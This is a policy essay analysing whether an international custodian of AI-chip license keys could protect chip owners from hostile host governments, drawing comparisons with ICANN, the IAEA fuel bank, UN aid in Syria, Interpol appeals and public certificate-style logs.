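A host government could also cut the data center's electricity. With cooling, an H100 takes about 1.4 kilowatts, so a data center with 1,000 of them needs about 1.4 megawatts. Diesel generators supplying that much power would burn roughly 9,000 liters a day. The data center would need a road tanker of fuel every three or four days, and the police could stop the tankers.

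The government could use company law to take over the chips without shutting them down. In March 2016 a Turkish court put *Zaman*, then the country's best-selving newspaper, under trustees, and within two days it was printing pro-government articles. If a court did the same to a data center company, the trustees could apply to the custodian for license renewals as the company's lawful managers. The custodian would renew the licenses, and the chips would keep running for whichever customers the trustees approved.

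Even if a license from abroad made a chip work, the host government could still make using it illegal. It could pass a law requiring every AI data center to hold a domestic permit as well, and jail anyone who operated without one, which would restore most of the power it lost by giving up the keys. A treaty could forbid members to ban the use of licensed chips, but members would want exceptions for fire safety, unpaid taxes and crime, and a hostile government could misuse any of these.

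The custodian would also need to know who was applying, and relying on the host's company register would restore the host's veto. To avoid this, manufacturers could give each buyer a secret key with the chips, and the custodian could accept any application signed with it. But the custodian would then know little about who was running the chips, and police could force an owner to hand over the key.

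Foreign keys help most where the government can't find or reach the chips. Two H100s use about as much power as a clothes dryer, so a newsroom could hide them in an ordinary building. A region outside the government's control could keep its data centers running. An owner could also drive chips over the border in a van, since 16 H100s fit in two servers of about 130 kilograms each. If the host held the only key, it could stop any of these chips by not renewing their licenses.

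### Making a denial visible or costly

Even if an international custodian can't stop a host government from blocking a firm's use of its chips, it may still be able to expose the block. A host that holds the keys can let the firm's license lapse and blame a backlog. That excuse isn't available when the custodian has signed the license, so if the chips are idle anyway, something else must have stopped them. A raid or court order would have witnesses, though the government could still pass off a power cut as a fault.

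The custodian might not notice that the chips had stopped running, because it can issue a license without knowing whether anyone is using the chip. A treaty could require chips to send signed activity reports, so that a sudden stop in the reports would prompt questions. The government would then have to give an explanation that outsiders could check.

Exposure alone won't deter a government that doesn't care what outsiders think. The treaty could add a penalty, such as holding back the country's next shipment of chips until the data center reopened. This might work on a government that depends on imported chips, but it would also hurt the country's other AI companies, and a state that made its own chips could ignore it.

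No international body has licensed AI chips, but several have controlled something valuable while governments kept their power over territory.

| International body | What it controlled | What governments kept | Who could apply to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICANN | The list of top-level internet domains | Blocking of websites, management of national domains | Each domain's manager |
| IAEA fuel bank | A reserve of uranium for reactor fuel | The host's territory, power supply and permit for the operator | Member states |
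| UN aid agencies in Syria | Food, medicine and trucks | Permission for convoys from Damascus | No formal application by civilians |
| Interpol | Circulation of wanted notices | Arrest and detention | Governments for notices, individuals for appeals |

### Domain names and nuclear fuel

The domain name system converts website names into numerical addresses. Its top level, the root zone, is a list of endings such as .com and .ru. ICANN, a California nonprofit, coordinates the list. Its affiliate PTI holds a root signing key that lets computers check that the system's entries are genuine.

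Under IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020), using the root key takes at least seven trusted people in four roles. Three of them must come from a group of seven "crypto officers", who keep the physical keys to safe deposit boxes. The designers calculated that even if 5% of trusted people were dishonest, the chance of finding a group able to misuse the key would be less than one in a million. This assumes that people turn dishonest independently, so it doesn't cover a government pressuring many of them at once.

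IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 officers from 13 countries, seven for each of two sites. It excludes anyone directly affiliated with ICANN, PTI or Verisign, the American company that maintains the root zone. But both sites are in the United States, according to IANA's *Launch TCR Selection* (2010), so one country's police can reach all the safes.

The officers also have no say over individual countries' domains. Their key protects the whole list, so withholding it would eventually affect everyone, much like withholding the shared chip signatures that Buterin proposed. To change a single domain's entry, the domain's manager sends a request, PTI checks it, and Verisign makes the change. Only that manager can ask to remove the record that connects the domain's own signing key to the root.

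Ukraine pressed ICANN to break with this practice in 2022. Four days after Russia began its full-scale invasion, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to revoke Russian top-level domains, have website security certificates cancelled and shut down root servers in Russia (Marby 2022). Göran Marby, ICANN's chief executive, refused. He wrote that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority" and that acting on one country's request about another's internal operations would permanently damage trust in the system, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask*. RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe, took a similar position when asked to revoke Russian organizations' addresses.

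ICANN's refusal is good evidence that a custodian can resist demands to cut off a whole country. It is much weaker evidence that a custodian can protect someone from their own hostile government. In the same week, Russian authorities blocked the websites of the radio station Echo of Moscow and the television channel TV Rain, and ICANN had no power to unblock them. Olive (2022), a senior ICANN official, called the daily management of national domains "a local responsibility" in *Reply to the Deputy Prime Minister, Minister of Digital Transformation of Ukraine*.

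A chip custodian that followed ICANN's practice would refuse a foreign request to stop the university's chips but might accept one from the university's own government. To protect the university, the custodian would have to deal directly with chip owners, as PTI does with the manager of each domain.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs a fuel bank that likewise protects states. It keeps 90 metric tons of low-enriched uranium, the fuel for most nuclear reactors, at a plant in Kazakhstan. A member state can buy some if exceptional circumstances have disrupted its supply and it can't get fuel any other way. The state must also have accepted comprehensive IAEA inspections, have no inspection issues under consideration by the agency's board, and pay to restock the bank, according to the IAEA's *Use of LEU stored at the Bank*. A power company whose own government had stopped it from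 buying fuel could not apply.

The fuel bank opened in December 2019, and no state had asked it for fuel by August 2024, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* (2024). So nobody knows how it would handle a disputed request. The IAEA's director general decides which requests qualify. When the bank was still a proposal, Carnegie Endowment (2009) doubted that the director general could judge why a supply had stopped, since the IAEA doesn't know the terms of commercial fuel contracts. A chip custodian would have similar trouble judging a government's claim that a data center's power was cut because of unpaid bills.

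The IAEA's agreement with Kazakhstan on a nuclear fuel bank shows how much a host may have to promise before a custodian can rely on property stored there. The IAEA owns the fuel, and no Kazakh official or court may search or confiscate it, according to the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement* (2016). If electricity or another service is interrupted, the authorities must treat the IAEA's needs as equal to those of the most important government institutions. If a breach by Kazakhstan forces the bank to leave the country, Kazakhstan must pay for the move.

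Despite these promises, Kazakhstan licenses the plant's operator, and Kazakh safety inspectors can enter without the IAEA's consent. When its board approved the plan, the IAEA announced that it also needed an agreement with Russia to transport the fuel across Russian territory.

States are unlikely to grant this kind of immunity to every private data center, but they might grant it to a few foreign landmark servers, which would make it harder for a host to justify unplugging them. They could also pay for an international reserve of computing power for owners whose governments had shut them down. Renting 10,000 H100s at $2 an hour each would cost about $175 million a year. Unlike uranium, computing power can be delivered over the internet, but the reserve would help only if owners could apply to it directly and still had a connection.

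### Aid that needed the government's consent

During Syria's civil war, UN agencies working from Damascus had food and medicine for opposition areas but needed the government's permission to deliver them. In March 2018, according to the World Health Organization, officials removed about 70% of the medical supplies from an approved convoy to eastern Ghouta, a besieged opposition area near Damascus.

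In July 2014, the UN Security Council partly bypassed the Syrian government by letting aid agencies enter through four border crossings from Turkey, Iraq and Jordan after notifying Damascus, without needing its consent. This worked because the government did not control the Syrian side of those crossings. The arrangement did little for besieged areas such as eastern Ghouta, where aid still had to pass through the government's lines.

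Chip licenses would be much easier than food to deliver to a besieged town, since they could be sent by satellite. But the town would also need the chips, power to run them and people to maintain them. As in Syria, international help would be more effective in areas the government had already lost than in areas its police and soldiers controlled.

The border authorization also had to be renewed regularly, and any permanent member of the Security Council could block renewal. Russia, an ally of the Syrian government, used this power to reduce the number of crossings to two in January 2020 and one that July. UN medical supplies for the Kurdish-held northeast then had to come through Damascus. In July 2023 Russia vetoed the renewal for the last crossing, and two days later Syria offered to let the UN use it for six months.

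If all members of an international chip custodian had to agree on every license renewal, a host government with no key of its own could still block a renewal by getting one allied member to refuse.

### Appeals without a government's support

An owner denied a license would need a way to appeal to the custodian that did not depend on its own government. Interpol, which passes information between the police forces of 196 countries, already offers this kind of appeal. At a government's request, it can circulate a Red Notice asking police in other countries to locate a wanted person and, where their law allows, provisionally arrest them. Each country decides what legal effect to give the notice.

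Interpol's constitution forbids it from "any intervention or activities of a political, military, religious or racial character" (quoted in Friling Law, *How To Challenge Politically Motivated And Abusive INTERPOL Red Notices*, 2026). Governments have nevertheless used Red Notices against critics in exile. After years of complaints, Interpol set up a task force in 2016 to check requests before circulating them. In 2017, a new statute made its review commission's decisions binding on Interpol.

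Anyone named in a notice can apply to the commission directly. The commission received 2,586 admissible requests in 2024, a record and more than two and a half times the 2017 number, according to Red Notice Law Journal's *INTERPOL's CCF annual activity report for 2024* (2026). A BBC investigation summarized in Zbruč's *Кремль використовує Інтерпол для переслідування своїх опонентів за кордоном* found that at least 700 people wanted by Russia complained over about a decade, and at least 400 of them won.

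So an individual can win an international appeal against a powerful state. But the success rate of roughly 57% covers only people who learned they were wanted and decided to complain, and those with strong cases were probably more likely to complain. They also won only after Interpol's system had transmitted the request.

Delay would be a bigger problem for a chip owner. The commission has nine months to decide whether to delete a notice, and fifteen 18-day licenses would expire in that time. ECBA (2026), an association of European defense lawyers, lists delays first among its concerns. Bromund, Grossman and Magri (2026) report in *Commission for the Control of INTERPOL’s Files Acknowledges and Addresses Delays* that the commission has acknowledged them. A chip custodian could solve this for its own refusals by renewing the license until it had decided the appeal.

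Staffing would also be easier if the custodian's officials reviewed only refusals. According to Red Notice Monitor, Interpol's task force has 45 people to check more than 10,000 Red Notices a year, or about one per person per working day. Software could approve nearly all of the roughly 55,000 licenses a day that a million chips would need. If the custodian wanted to refuse one in a thousand, officials would have 55 cases a day to review.

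Winning an appeal would not necessarily restart the chips. Moroccan police arrested Idris Hasan, a Uyghur activist, at Casablanca airport in July 2021 because of a Red Notice requested by China. Interpol withdrew the notice the next month, but Hasan spent 43 months in jail, according to Tatlow (2026), in *Interpol meets in Hong Kong as regimes weaponize its powerful 'notices'*. Interpol had no power to make Morocco release him, even after correcting its own mistake. A custodian that reversed a refusal would likewise be unable to restart the chips if the host kept the data center closed.

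The UN has another form of direct appeal. The Security Council keeps a list of people and companies linked to Al-Qaeda and Islamic State, whose assets every UN member must freeze. At first, people on the list had to persuade a government to take up their case. In 2008 the European Union's highest court struck down the EU's freeze on the assets of a Saudi businessman, Yassin Kadi, because he had not had a fair chance to defend himself. The following year, the Security Council created an ombudsperson to hear appeals directly from those on the list.

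Since 2011, if the ombudsperson recommends taking a name off the list, the name comes off after 60 days unless all 15 members of the sanctions committee agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the full Security Council. Before then, a single member could keep a name on the list by objecting to its removal. A chip treaty could adopt a similar rule, under which an independent reviewer's decision to renew a license would stand unless every council member voted against it.

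The ombudsperson covers only this list, and governments can withhold secret evidence from the office. A chip owner accused of links to a forbidden AI project might face similar secrecy.

### Public logs of license decisions

A public log could show whether the custodian treated owners equally. Websites already have something similar. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued security certificates for websites, and created false ones that someone used to spy on Gmail users in Iran. Google's Chrome browser later began to require evidence that new certificates had been entered in public logs, so that the owner of a website could spot a false one. A log of chip licenses could work as follows:

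1. The owner sends an application to the log, which returns a signed and dated receipt.
2. If the authority approves, it signs a license and adds it to the log.
3. The log's operator computes a short digital fingerprint of all the entries and publishes it. Any later change to an entry would change the fingerprint, and outsiders keep copies so they can compare.
4. The owner gives the chip the license and a proof that it is in the log. In a log with a million entries, this takes about 20 codes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in all.

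An authority can prove that it issued a license by showing the file, but it can't prove in the same way that it didn't issue one, because the file could be on any memory stick. If chips accept only logged licenses, a secret license won't work, and the authority only has to show that the license isn't in the log.

The domain name system handles the same problem with "authenticated denial of existence". It sorts names and signs a statement that two of them are adjacent, which proves that no name exists between them. An authority could do the same with its current licenses, sorted by device ID. If chips 4101 and 4107 were adjacent in the list, chip 4105 could not have a license. A rival state could check this for every chip that the host had reported missing.

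The proof works only if everyone sees the same log. A dishonest operator could show rivals one version and give a secret data center another. To prevent this, chips could require several independent witnesses to sign each fingerprint. The witnesses could then stop chips by refusing to sign, but they could not single out an owner, because each fingerprint covers every license in the log.

A missing license does not prove selective denial, since the owner may never have applied. A dated receipt shows that the authority had an application and left it unanswered. Owners should be able to submit applications through any of several countries, so that the host government does not control who gets a receipt.

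Even a complete log would be weak evidence of motive in a single case. Suppose ordinary delays make 2% of all renewals late. About seven in every 1,000 owners who apply 20 times a year would then have three or more late renewals in a year by chance, and the authority could claim that a newspaper's cloud company was one of them. The authority would find it much harder to explain away a pattern, such as most of a country's late renewals coming from one minority region.

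Publishing the log could also expose owners, because anyone who knew a chip's device ID could see when it received a license. The log could replace device IDs with codes that change at each renewal, but researchers would then need some protected way to group the entries by region. If the host stopped chips with a raid or a power cut, the log would still show their licenses as valid.

### When the custodian is captured

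The arrangement depends on a custodian that states and owners can trust. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes it as extremely difficult to find or create an institution that all major powers would trust to enforce rules on AI. If one government, or a few acting together, gained control over the custodian, they could do harm that no single host government could.

Under national licensing, an exiled publisher's chips in Germany would depend only on the German authorities. International custody could also give a say to the government the publisher had fled. Interpol is an example of an international body that can give governments such influence abroad. Igor Pestrikov, a Russian businessman who sought asylum in France, had his bank accounts blocked after Russia circulated a request for his arrest through Interpol's system, according to Meta.mk's *Истрага открива дека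 Русија ја користи листата на Интерпол за да таргетира*. He believes Russia pursued him because he refused government demands to sell his metals only within the country.

The information a custodian holds can be as useful to a hostile government as the decisions it makes. Zbruč reports that leaked files suggest Interpol gave Russia details about the movements of Lyubov Sobol, an ally of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. A chip custodian with a register of owners could likewise reveal where an exile's computers are.

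Interpol added checks on Russian requests after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. A whistleblower told the BBC that it quietly dropped some of these checks in 2025, while Interpol says it has strengthened its safeguards in recent years. Bringing in more countries doesn't automatically help, since many governments have critics abroad. Tajikistan has ten million people but had the third-highest number of Red Notices in force in 2024, according to la diaria's *Alerta roja para los opositores*.

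Powerful members could also trade refusals, as the holders of shared keys could. A larger council would make the votes for such a deal harder to collect, unless some members had vetoes, as Russia did over aid to Syria.

Governments can also put pressure on the custodian's staff. Meng Hongwei was president of Interpol and a Chinese vice minister of public security when he disappeared on a trip to China in 2018. A Chinese court later sentenced him to 13 and a half years in prison for bribery. Bribery by outsiders is another risk. Prosecutors in Paris have described a scheme in which fugitives bribed officials, particularly in Moldova, to block or erase Red Notices, according to Mesazona's *Interpol General Assembly Inches Forward on Transparency, Still Needs Reform Strategy* (2024). Someone with a forbidden AI project might similarly try to bribe officials for a license.

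The country where a custodian has its offices has special influence over it. The US government had to approve changes to the internet's root zone until 2016. That year, an American appeals court considered whether victims of terrorism who had won damages against Iran could seize Iran's top-level domain from ICANN. The court did not allow the seizure, partly because it would harm other people who relied on the system, but American judges still had the power to decide what happened to a foreign country's domain.

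Legal immunity would protect a custodian from such lawsuits, but it would also stop owners the custodian had wronged from suing it. In *The Need to Reject Interpol’s Privileges and Immunities Agreement*, Bromund, Magri and Grossman (2026) urge governments to reject the proposed agreement, which they think would make it easier for autocratic governments to persecute people who have fled abroad. The Kadi case suggests that outside courts can be useful, since the UN created its ombudsperson after a court refused to defer to the Security Council.

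A treaty could give the country where the chips are located a separate key that is enough to keep them running. A captured custodian could then stop an exile's chips in Germany only if Germany also refused a license. But every host could also license its own projects that the treaty forbids, so the treaty could safely allow these keys only for clusters too small to train a dangerous model.
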